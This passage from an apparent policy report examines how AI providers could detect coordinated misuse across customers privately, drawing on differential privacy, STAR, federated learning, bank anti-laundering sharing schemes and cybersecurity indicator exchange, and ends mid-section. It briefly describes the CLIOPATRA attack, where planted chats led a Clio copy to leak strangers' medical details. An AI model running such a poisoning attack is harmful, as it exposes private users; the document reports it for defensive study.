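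The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a common protocol for systems like this. The draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, had reached version 20 by October 2026 but wasn't yet a standard.

Simple sums of this kind need a list of indicators in advance, and nobody would know to include the gang's made-up supplier. STAR, which researchers at the browser company Brave designed for collecting browser statistics, needs no such list. Each customer encrypts its indicator with a key computed from the indicator, so everyone reporting the same indicator uses the same key. The customer then sends the encrypted indicator with one piece of the key. If the threshold is three, any three pieces rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it, so the server can read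 an indicator only after three customers have reported it.

A server could try to get around the threshold by guessing an email address and computing its key. To counter this, STAR mixes into the key a secret held by a separate server, which can limit the number of guesses. The collecting server still learns how many reports share each hidden value, even below the threshold. Dishonest customers can also unlock another customer's report by submitting a guessed address. If two of them do this and the server can then read the address, they have helped expose a third customer's user.

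STAR suits coordinated misuse better than most counting methods because a provider can choose a low threshold. The provider would need a threshold of two to catch the invoice gang, which used only two customers' products. At that level, the server would also read every harmless name that at least two customers had reported.

In federated learning, customers help train a shared detector instead of sharing indicators. Each customer trains a copy on its own logs and sends back only the changes to the model, which the provider averages. Since the changes can reveal something about the logs, secure aggregation hides each customer's contribution. In a simple version, Quillmark adds a random number to its change and Deskhand subtracts the same number from its own, so the total stays correct. Google has used this approach to train models on people's phones, and Seth, in *Deploying Cryptography in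 Practice*, lists it among Google's working systems.

Federated learning could ease a problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), where 50 companies may each dismiss the same false alarm without Anthropic learning of it. The companies could jointly train the monitor to ignore the harmless tool that triggered the alarm, although Anthropic would first have to change its promise not to train classifiers on EFS data. But each company's monitor would still check only that company's traffic, so federated learning wouldn't reveal that a Quillmark user and a Deskhand user belong to the same gang.

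### What differential privacy promises

An exact total can reveal who contributed to it. If the count for a bank account number goes from 2 to 3 on the day Northmere joins the system, everyone who sees the totals can tell that Northmere reported it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results.

Let D be the data from all customers, and D′ the same data with one customer removed or added. A counting system M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E,

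Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one customer can affect the result, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, which designers often set to one in a million or less. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with Northmere's data as without it, so the result reveals little about Northmere.

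Suppose a provider wants to find indicators that several customers have reported. Each customer may report at most one indicator, ε is 1, and a million candidates have a true count of zero because nobody has reported them. The provider adds Laplace noise to each count. This noise is a random number that is usually small and equally likely to be positive or negative. With these settings, the chance that it exceeds a positive value t is ½ × e^(−t).

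If the provider raises an alarm whenever a noisy count exceeds t, the million unused indicators will produce 500,000 × e^(−t) false alarms on average. That is about 25,000 at t = 3, and the provider has to raise t to 13 to reduce it to about one.

A campaign that touched three customers has a true count of 3, so it crosses the threshold only if the noise adds more than 10, which happens about once in 44,000 tries. A campaign would have to affect around 13 customers for the provider to have an even chance of noticing it.

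These settings also favor the provider. If each customer could report ten indicators, the noise would have to be ten times as large and the threshold would rise to about 131. Repeated counts also weaken the privacy guarantee, because their ε values add up under the simplest accounting. A provider that counted every week and wanted a total ε of 1 for the year would need a threshold of about 680, though more careful accounting would lower it.

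### Why better noise won't help

When δ is zero, this problem arises with any kind of noise, not just Laplace noise. By the definition above, removing one customer can then reduce the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing three can reduce it by a factor of at most e^(3ε), which is about 20 when ε is 1. So if the system raises a false alarm for an unused indicator once in a million times, it can raise an alarm for a three-customer campaign at most about 20 times in a million.

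A provider can avoid false alarms for unused indicators by considering only reported ones. It still needs a similar threshold, because an indicator that only one customer has reported must stay hidden except with probability δ. With Laplace noise, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 14.

Differential privacy conflicts with the purpose of the search because it ensures that a handful of customers can barely affect what the provider learns, and a campaign might involve only three. STAR's exact threshold shows the same conflict. With a threshold of three, the server can read an indicator if three customers report it, but not if only two do. This makes STAR useful for detection, but it isn't differentially private because one customer's report can decide the result.

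Larger campaigns are easier to find, especially if the guarantee protects each account instead of each customer. In the example above, an indicator shared by all 29 accounts that produced fake news in Bangladesh would almost certainly cross the threshold of 13. Thousands of accounts copying a model with one fixed prompt would far exceed it. But the invoice gang has only five accounts, which is below the threshold. A guarantee that protects only single accounts could also reveal a business secret that appeared in hundreds of one customer's accounts.

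### Narrower lists and weaker guarantees

The provider could search for fewer indicators, such as a thousand from accounts it has already banned, or accept a larger ε. The table shows how much this helps in the same example, with each threshold set so that the provider expects one false alarm.

| Unused candidate indicators | ε | Threshold | Chance of finding a three-customer campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
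| 1,000,000 | 1 | 13.1 | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 3.3 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.1 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.6 | 99.8% |

Using a list taken from banned accounts and setting ε = 4 together make the search work, but each has a drawback. The list can reveal where a known gang has moved, but not a gang that nobody has caught. With ε = 4, a result can be 55 times as likely with one customer's data as without it. A customer might accept that for a count of stolen payment cards but refuse it for anything computed from legal documents.

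The provider could instead drop differential privacy for matches and control who sees them. Customers would submit encrypted indicators, and the system would decrypt only those that at least two customers had reported. A small review team would see the decrypted indicators, but not the prompts they came from, and would ask the customers who reported them for permission before looking further.

Controlled disclosure gives no mathematical protection to an honest customer whose indicator happens to match, so that customer's privacy depends on the reviewers and their rules. Anthropic made a similar choice when it turned off Clio's minimum group sizes for safety work. For coordinated misuse, controlled disclosure looks more promising than adding noise because it can work for groups of two or three. The provider could still use differential privacy for the statistics it publishes, such as how many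 matches it found each month.

### Private statistics about AI use

Researchers have tested differential privacy on chatbot conversations, mainly to learn what people use chatbots for. They did so partly because informal protections can fail. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack on a local copy of Clio, in which planted chats led the system to include a stranger's details in its summaries. Attackers who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the disease from up to 65 percent of the invented medical chats they targeted.

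*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does a similar job to Clio but is differentially private from start to finish. The system groups conversations by their embeddings with a noisy version of k-means and drops any group whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model summarizes each group from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

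The Urania paper tests its system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compares the summaries with those of a simplified copy of Clio. With the noise switched off, the topic overlap between the two sets of summaries was 0.907. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 groups with an overlap of 0.723, and at the strictest, about 300 groups with an overlap of 0.078. Even reducing the ε for the grouping stage from 10 to 8 lowered the overlap to 0.461, though Urania lost only 11 percent of its summaries. The researchers suspect that the noisy grouping leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

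The strictest setting wasn't very strict, either. Its ε values add up to about 5 across all the stages, including the choice of keywords, and the loosest setting's add up to about 17. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so someone with 200 conversations gets much weaker protection.

A language model comparing the summaries preferred Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept them short and focused. When it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence that an investigator could rely on Urania's summaries. Urania would have particular trouble with the invoice gang, because the made-up supplier wouldn't be among its 200 keywords and the gang's five requests would go unnoticed in a large group of payment reminders.

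Later work has improved the statistics without removing this limit. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has analysts write down their questions first, then sorts conversations into categories that could answer them. It publishes a table of artificial records whose statistics resemble those of the real ones. On another public set of conversations, this method answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often, on average, than the best earlier method.

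Chen and colleagues note that private discovery can miss rare categories, so SHIP also has a language model suggest likely ones from its general knowledge. A model could probably suggest "requests to change a supplier's bank details" without reading any logs, and a provider could then track whether that category was growing. But the model couldn't suggest the name of a supplier that the gang had just invented.

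### What companies already use

Google has used several of these methods outside experiments, including in its advertising system. Google's *Sharing our latest differential privacy milestones and advancements* describes a differentially private system that covers three billion devices and helped engineers find out why some smart home devices were crashing. A common fault is easy to detect in noisy counts because many devices report it.

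Google has also applied Urania to real conversations in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of how people use its image generator. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that also relies on trusted execution environments. A language model inside the protected hardware labels the data, and analysts receive only noisy statistics. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* adds that outsiders can inspect all the processing on the servers. An AI provider could use the same design to count types of misuse across customers who don't want its staff reading their prompts.

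Versions of Prio have also been used, including for statistics from Covid exposure-notification apps. The fuzzy matching protocols are still research prototypes, and SHIP's published results come from test data. No AI provider appears to have announced using any of these methods to link misuse across customers. Banks have come closer by running trials that look for fraud across several institutions' records.

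### Encryption doesn't supply permission

The GDPR and the customers' agreements still apply when email addresses are encrypted before being compared. A provider that runs the comparison for its customers still needs their instructions, even if its staff never see a readable record. The FTC's staff take a similar view of hashed identifiers, and warn that the identifiers' opacity "cannot be an excuse for improper use or disclosure".

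Encryption can still strengthen the legal case, because companies can more easily argue that a search for fraud is strictly necessary and proportionate when they learn nothing about people who don't match. The operator of a server that holds only one random-looking piece of each Prio report might even argue, after *EDPS v SRB*, that it holds no personal data.

However well the protocol protects everyone else, a match tells at least one company something new about a person. If Quillmark learns that one of its users also has a banned account at Deskhand, Deskhand has disclosed that fact. Before comparing anything, the two companies would have to agree who may see a match, whether one match is enough to close an account, and how the user can challenge it.

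## What do banks' fraud-sharing arrangements show?

Banks have faced these questions for more than 20 years, because money launderers also spread their work over many companies. Suppose the invoice gang's letters succeed, and bookkeepers at six building firms pay the made-up supplier. The gang splits the money among ten "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts, at four other banks. Each mule keeps a small cut and sends the rest to a company abroad. The building firms' banks record payments to a new supplier, and the mules' banks record customers who received some money and moved it on, none of which looks unusual by itself.

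AML Intelligence (2023) reports an estimate that €16 billion in criminal money is laundered in the Netherlands each year, often by networks that use several banks. A bank that looks for such networks on its own, using fixed rules such as a limit on transfer size, raises mostly false alarms. *Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, cites estimates that 90 to 95 percent of all alerts are false.

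A mule's bank could learn more by asking the building firm's bank about the payment, but both banks owe their customers confidentiality. The United States, Singapore and the EU have each passed laws that let banks share information despite this duty.

| | Section 314(b), United States | COSMIC, Singapore | Article 75, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2001 | April 1, 2024 | July 10, 2027 |
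| Who may share | Registered financial institutions that must run anti-laundering programmes | Six large banks, on a platform the regulator owns | Businesses under anti-laundering rules, and public authorities, after supervisors check their partnership |
| What triggers sharing | Suspicion of possible money laundering or terrorist financing | Listed warning signs in a customer's profile or behaviour | A customer's higher risk, or a need for more information to judge the risk |
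| Protection from liability | Covers sharing, and not telling the customer about it | Covers civil claims if the bank acts in good faith and with reasonable care | None specific to sharing |
| Customer safeguards | Limits on use; data security; no right to be told | The bank must make its own assessment and let the customer explain before it ends the relationship | The bank must make its own assessment and keep records; privacy assessment; human oversight of AI results |

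### Section 314(b)

Congress passed section 314(b) as part of the USA PATRIOT Act, after the September 11 attacks. *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, sets out the detailed conditions. To share information, a bank must register every year with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, and check that the other bank has registered too. It may use what it receives to find and report laundering or terrorist financing, to decide whether to open or keep an account or make a payment, and to comply with related rules. A bank that breaks these conditions can lose its protection from lawsuits, which gives it a good reason to protect other banks' data.

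A bank can share information just by asking a question. For example, the mule's bank might ask the building firm's bank whether the supplier is real. FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* describes two ways such a question can lead to a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to alert the authorities. The bank that asked may use the answer to complete its investigation, or the bank that received the question may start to investigate its own customer. Asking therefore reveals some of the first bank's suspicion, even if the other bank never replies.

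Banks were long unsure whether they could share information about fraud. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced guidance that they could. *Beyond AML*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, lists IP addresses, device numbers, surveillance video, and decisions to close accounts among the things they may share. They can also warn a bank that has no known connection to the suspect. So a bank could circulate the made-up supplier's account number before the gang tried to use it elsewhere.

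However, the legal protection for sharing fraud information may not hold up in court. Daniel Stipano, a former official at a US bank regulator, told American Banker (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*) that the statute covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that no court has tested the protection. The banking industry wants Congress to write it into law, partly because a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

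Banks and other institutions use the scheme, but its benefit is hard to measure. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN (2024) counted 7,790 registered institutions and more than 26,400 suspicious activity reports that mentioned section 314(b), up from 17,384 reports in calendar year 2020. Only about 1,300 institutions filed those reports, equal to one-sixth of the number registered. The reports made up well under 1 percent of the roughly 4.6 million suspicious activity reports FinCEN received that year. Banks may have used the scheme without mentioning it in a report, and the figures don't show how many of the reports led to a conviction or recovered any money.

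### COSMIC

COSMIC is a platform for sharing information about suspicious customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, built it with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. ZDNET's *Banks in Singapore begin sharing data to combat financial crime* reports that confidentiality rules had previously stopped banks from warning each other about unusual customer activity.

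The banks can share more as their suspicion grows. If a customer shows enough warning signs, a bank can ask another bank that deals with the same customer for information. It needs stronger signs to send information without being asked, and even stronger signs to put the customer on a watchlist that all six banks can see.

COSMIC covers a narrow range of crimes, and sharing is voluntary for now. Rahmat Lim's *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*, a law firm's summary, says COSMIC focuses on three risks in commercial banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. COSMIC might cover the invoice gang's fake supplier if the supplier had a company account, but probably not the mules' personal accounts.

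### Article 75

*Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, gives customers the most detailed protection of the three. Members of a partnership must first assess the privacy risks and have supervisors check their arrangements, and they must record each exchange. A bank must assess another member's information before acting on it against a customer. If the bank then refuses or drops the customer, its records must show that some of the information came from the partnership.

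These conditions make sharing harder to start. Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* calls the American scheme the "gold standard" and says much of the European text still needs interpretation. The EU's board of privacy regulators (EDPB) and its new anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) announced in July 2026 that they were preparing joint guidelines. According to AMLP Forum, these will cover how to structure partnerships to detect more crime without weakening data protection.

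All three laws have a weakness against coordinated misuse, because a bank generally needs some reason to be interested in a customer before it can share that customer's data. The ten mules may give no bank such a reason, so somebody would have to combine the records of customers whom nobody suspects to find them.

### The Dutch banks that pooled first

In July 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). They planned to screen all transfers between them for unusual patterns, starting with corporate clients, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020). TMNL replaced clients' identities with codes before analysing the payments.

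TMNL's legal basis was uncertain from the start. The Dutch central bank stated in draft guidance that a bank may not outsource the ongoing monitoring of its customers. TMNL argued in response that monitoring has four main parts, including designing the process and executing it, and asked the central bank to add this to the guidance. The Dutch government proposed a law to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis, but the national privacy regulator warned that it would allow mass surveillance by banks.

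Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that the EU regulation allows joint monitoring of only some transaction data, broadly that of higher-risk customers. TMNL's method needed data on all the other customers too. O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind down TMNL's operations and look for a model that would fit the new law. The regulation wouldn't apply for another three years, but the banks evidently saw little point in building a system they would have to dismantle.

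Replacing names with codes didn't save TMNL, because the regulation restricts whose data banks may pool as well as how they protect it. An AI provider could have the same problem if it built a detector on a broad reading of its customer agreements and a court or regulator later read them more narrowly.

### How much does pooling help?

Project Aurora tested the kind of pooling that TMNL wanted, using invented payments so that it needed nobody's permission. BIS simulated two months of transactions among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added two kinds of laundering: networks of accounts that split and recombine money, as the invoice gang's mules do, and "smurfing", which breaks large sums into amounts too small to require reporting. Each record contained little more than the sender, the recipient, their institutions and countries, the amount,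 the time and the payment method.

BIS compared fixed rules with several kinds of machine learning, first on each institution's own data and then on pooled data. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts, did best on the pooled data. It found about 80 percent of the launderers when given the payments from all six countries.

BIS then added privacy protection by encrypting account identifiers and other personal details and adding noise to the payment data. It had hoped to use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, for everything, but the encrypted payments were too large to process. In two arrangements, participants also shared model updates through federated learning.

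| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms, compared with one bank's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, fixed rules | Up to 25% | None (baseline) |
| One bank, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| National pools, privacy protection | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One cross-border pool, privacy protection | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools that share model updates | About 70% | Over 75% |
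| No pool; banks share model updates | Between 60% and 70% | 40% |

BIS reports that pooling data with privacy protection can find three times as many launderers and cut false alarms by up to 80 percent. If a bank's rules raised 1,000 alerts a year and 950 were false, gains of that size would cut false alerts to 190 and raise correct ones from 50 to 150. The share of alerts that were correct would rise from 5 to 44 percent.

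But much of the threefold gain comes from replacing fixed rules with machine learning, which one bank can do alone. Machine learning on a single bank's data found more than half the launderers. Pooling banks' data with privacy protection raised that share to about 75 percent, a relative gain of at most about half. An AI provider that already uses good classifiers should expect a gain closer to that than to threefold.

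The last row of the table is the most relevant to customers who want to keep their logs to themselves. When banks shared only model updates, they found more launderers than they did with rules, but false alarms fell no further than with machine learning at a single bank. Each bank got better at recognising its own suspicious customers but still couldn't trace the money to the next bank.

Real payments would be harder to analyse. BIS assumed that every institution recorded complete data in the same format and that launderers didn't change their methods. Its simulated laundering schemes lasted at most 14 days, while real ones can last longer. BIS announced plans for tests under real-world conditions in *Project Aurora* (2025), a page on the project's second phase.

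Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported similar results from experiments with 13 financial institutions. A fraud detector trained by federated learning on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. This comparison measures the benefit of collaboration better than Aurora's threefold gain does, because both models used machine learning. But the announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector can find twice as much fraud by flagging more payments.

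In a separate experiment, the institutions checked information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions but does not appear to have published any results from it. The best public figures on the benefits of pooling therefore come from simulations. Section 314(b) has operated for two decades without producing a comparable measurement.

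### When one bank's mistake spreads

Suppose a café owner deposits a lot of cash, and her bank wrongly suspects laundering and closes her account. Under section 314(b), the bank can tell a second bank about the closure, and the second bank can use that information to turn her down. A third bank may then learn that two others have rejected her and take this as strong evidence against her, although both decisions rest on the same mistake. Nobody has to tell her about the sharing, so she may not know what to correct.

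Banks have little reason to give a customer under suspicion the benefit of the doubt. BIS cites a bank director who told a supervisor that an ordinary customer stops being profitable after a single manual review. A bank that misses a launderer risks a penalty. BIS warns that banks may respond by dropping whole groups of risky customers, known as "de-risking", which can leave people without access to financial services.

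Shared suspicion does exclude innocent people, but there are no good figures on how often, partly because many never learn why a bank refused them. In the UK, members of the fraud-prevention service Cifas can record a warning about a customer in a shared database, where it may stay for six years. The financial ombudsman has repeatedly told banks to remove warnings that the evidence didn't justify. In the Netherlands, the finance minister told the lower house of parliament that he was considering a basic payment account for businesses. He was responding to exclusion under anti-laundering rules generally, not specifically to information sharing.

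The Singaporean and European rules reduce this risk by requiring each bank to reach its own conclusion. The EU's requirement to record the source also helps, because a reviewer can discover that three suspicions all came from one bank. But the second bank's assessment is of little use if the first bank shares only "Account closed, suspected fraud", because that leaves very little to check.

AI providers could do similar harm. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 1,000 honest accounts and nine abusive ones. If a provider shared every flag with two competitors, all three companies could ban the honest account holders. Since only a few companies offer the most capable models, these people would have fewer alternatives than the café owner.

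### What AI providers could copy

AI providers could adopt several of the banks' rules by contract. As in COSMIC, a provider could ask a narrow question on weak evidence but would need strong evidence to warn all the others. The contract could also require providers to attach the original source to every warning, use warnings only to stop misuse, and investigate before banning anyone. A court might still decide that sharing broke a customer agreement or a privacy law, because a contract between providers can't give them the legal protection that section 314(b) gives banks.

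API providers would find the banks' detection results harder to reproduce. Banks verify who their customers are, so two banks can usually confirm that they are discussing the same person or company. A provider may know an API customer's end user only as a hashed label, or not at all.

Payments also connect accounts in a way that prompts don't. When a mule sends money abroad, the record lists both the sender and the recipient, and the recipient's bank has a matching record. Aurora's best model could follow these connections through the network. Nothing in a request made through Quillmark points to a request made through Deskhand, so a provider has to infer the connection. Aurora also needed only a few standard fields for each payment, while the evidence in a prompt may be spread through pages of confidential text.

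AI providers have one advantage over the five Dutch banks, which had to create a separate body to combine their records. A single provider already processes the requests of all its direct customers, so looking for connections among them resembles a bank looking for connections among its own accounts, which banks do routinely. But banks have a much clearer right to do this because the law requires them to watch for money laundering. A provider usually acts on its customer's instructions and has no general duty to look for fraud.

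AI providers can't simply join the banks' schemes either. If OpenAI found the made-up supplier's account number in a prompt, it couldn't use section 314(b) to warn the supplier's bank, because the law covers only financial institutions with anti-laundering programmes. The bank could lawfully warn thousands of other institutions about the account number, but the law wouldn't protect it if it told OpenAI.

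## What does cybersecurity sharing show, and how far have AI companies adopted it?

Companies that defend computer networks warn their rivals about attackers by sending indicators, such as the hash of a malicious program or the network address it contacts, which another company can look up in its own records. They rarely send a customer's files. The US law that protects companies when they share these warnings covers businesses in any industry, including AI providers.

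Much of this exchange happens through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry. The US government first called for them in 1998, and banks, hospitals, electricity companies and technology firms now have their own. An ISAC collects indicators from its members and passes them on, often without naming the member that was attacked.

### One indicator, from one company to another

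Suppose an employee at Northmere, the fictional insurer, opens an attachment that looks like a customer's claim. The attachment installs a program that copies files to a server abroad. Northmere's security team has a lot of evidence about the attack, but another company needs very little of it to protect itself.

| What Northmere has | Does Northmere share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the program | Yes | It identifies the exact file and reveals nothing about Northmere |
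| Network address of the server | Yes | Other companies can search their logs for it |
| Attachment's name, "Claim 48213 J Weber" | Only as "Claim [number] [name]" | Weber is a real policyholder |
| Text of the email | No, only a one-line description | It quotes from Weber's claim |
| Name of the employee | No | Nobody needs it to detect the attack |
| The copied files | No | They are customers' records |

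The indicator then travels in four steps:

1. Northmere writes the hash in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format that different companies' software can read. The record also gives the kind of threat, the date from which the indicator is valid and, if Northmere wishes, an expiry date.
2. Northmere adds a Traffic Light Protocol marking, which tells recipients how far they may pass the record on.
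3. Northmere's software uploads the record to its ISAC's server using TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a protocol for moving such records between computers. Other members' software checks the server regularly and downloads anything new.
4. A second insurer's email filter finds the same program in two inboxes and deletes it. The insurer can report a "sighting", which tells the others that it has seen the program without telling them whose inbox it was in.

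A red marking restricts a record to the people who received it. Amber lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, and a stricter amber marking excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication. The markings have no legal force of their own, so a member that ignores them mainly risks losing other members' trust.

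The insurers share only the indicator, so neither sees the other's email. But Northmere had to recognise the attack before it had an indicator to send. Likewise, if neither Quillmark nor Deskhand suspects the invoice gang, they have no indicator to share.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the US government. It also lets them monitor their own systems for security purposes, and other companies' systems with written consent. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act shields companies from liability for sharing, including under antitrust law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that indicators sent to the government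 are exempt from public disclosure requests, and that sending them does not waive legal privilege.

In return, a company that shares an indicator must first remove anything that it knows to be personal information about a specific individual and that isn't directly related to the threat. Northmere would have to remove Weber's name but could keep the attacker's email address. The duty covers only what the company knows to be personal, so the company doesn't have to investigate every string of characters.

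Because the Act authorises sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", an AI provider wouldn't need to argue under the Stored Communications Act that sending an indicator to a competitor protects its own rights or property. But the Act expressly leaves contracts in force, including terms of service, so a provider that has promised Quillmark not to disclose its prompts must still keep that promise. A US statute also can't supply permission that the GDPR requires.

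The Act also defines a threat narrowly. The definition covers unauthorised efforts to harm the security of computer systems or the information on them, but excludes conduct that merely breaks a consumer service's terms. Storm-2139's stolen keys fit the definition well. The invoice gang probably doesn't, because it persuades bookkeepers to pay without breaking into anything, and the fake news from Bangladesh almost certainly doesn't.

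Model copying is harder to classify. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call that existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add definitions for "things like distillation attacks".

On December 5, 2026, the Act was in force under an extension that runs to December 11. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later. It expired again on January 30, 2026, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a law firm's summary, reports that President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on February 3. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill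 includes one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants limits on government pressure over online speech in exchange for his support.

The lapses are a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Daniel hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing while the protection lacked a long-term renewal, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Companies that already trust each other may keep sharing without firm protection. AI providers are only beginning to share, so an expiry could affect them more.

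### Does the sharing work?

Official audits of Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's own channel, are discouraging. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the program, which distributes indicators by computer to companies and public bodies. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information's quality, partly because few participants contributed indicators of their own. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants by more than half.

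Much of that collapse happened because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The channel's high volume had depended heavily on that single source. AI providers could easily end up in the same position if one company's investigators supplied most of the indicators and the others mainly received them.

Private threat intelligence services have problems with coverage and speed. Xander Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading providers. Even for 22 attack groups that both tracked, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 percent on average. When both had the same indicator, one received it about a month after the other, by which time an attacker who changes servers every week would have moved to new ones.

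The small overlap suggests that each company sees only a fraction of the attackers' activity, so combining their knowledge could help a lot. It also means that a company with a long list of indicators may still recognise very few of the attacks that reach it.

In 2022 Bouwman and colleagues studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared web addresses used in Covid-related attacks. Most of the coalition's data came from existing sources. Its automatic quality check kept false alarms low, but it also rejected many of the volunteers' submissions because other security tools hadn't yet flagged them. The new information was in the small part of the list that concerned Covid. Existing abuse detection systems had already flagged 58 percent of the addresses on the whole list, but only 25 percent of the Covid ones. If a sharing scheme for AI misuse accepted only indicators that several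 providers had confirmed, it would likewise make fewer mistakes but discard much of the new information.

None of these figures measures how many attacks sharing prevented. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the lack of such measures.

### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights child sexual exploitation online, runs a programme closer to what AI providers need. Lantern, launched in 2023, lets companies such as Discord, Google, Meta and Roblox warn each other about people who move between platforms. An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging service and store images on a third site, so each company sees only part of the activity.

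Companies share "signals", including email addresses, usernames, image hashes and keywords that offenders use. During the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses, and Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts as a result.

The Tech Coalition counted 768,044 signals in Lantern by the end of 2023. Companies added another 296,336 in 2024, for a total of 1,064,380, and took action against about 102,000 accounts that year with Lantern's help. The account figure shows that companies acted on the data, which a count of signals alone would not. It doesn't show how many of those accounts the companies would have found anyway, or how many people they banned by mistake.

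Before the launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy. Companies must apply, sign an agreement and undergo regular reviews. A company that receives a signal must treat it as a lead and check the account against its own rules before acting. The receiving company can then catch the sender's mistakes, provided it has its own evidence to examine.

Lantern also deals with conduct that every participant bans and most countries treat as a serious crime. AI providers would agree less often on whether a request to find weaknesses in software is misuse, because it could come from a thief or a hired tester.

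### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, runs the main information-sharing channel between AI companies. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

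The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members may share information about possible attackers and cyber threat indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

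Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including profiling attackers, improving misuse detectors and testing models. For example, a company can't use a competitor's jailbreak examples to improve its marketing tools.

These categories cover some kinds of coordinated misuse better than others. A member could report stolen keys or a network of fake accounts as unauthorised access. It would have more trouble reporting the invoice gang, whose requests exploit no weakness, go through paid accounts at honest companies and require no dangerous capability. The Forum deliberately chose a narrow scope, arguing that broad sharing overwhelms participants with low-value information. That argument is reasonable, and the Covid coalition supports it, but the narrow scope leaves no obvious channel for reporting ordinary fraud.

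According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026), members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with other AI developers next.

In May the Frontier Model Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no figures for indicators shared, accounts closed or attacks stopped, so outsiders can't compare its results with Lantern's. Of the specific material it says members have exchanged, only jailbreak collections clearly come from prompts, and a provider can rewrite or invent a jailbreak example without using a customer's text.

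### Sharing notes about model copying

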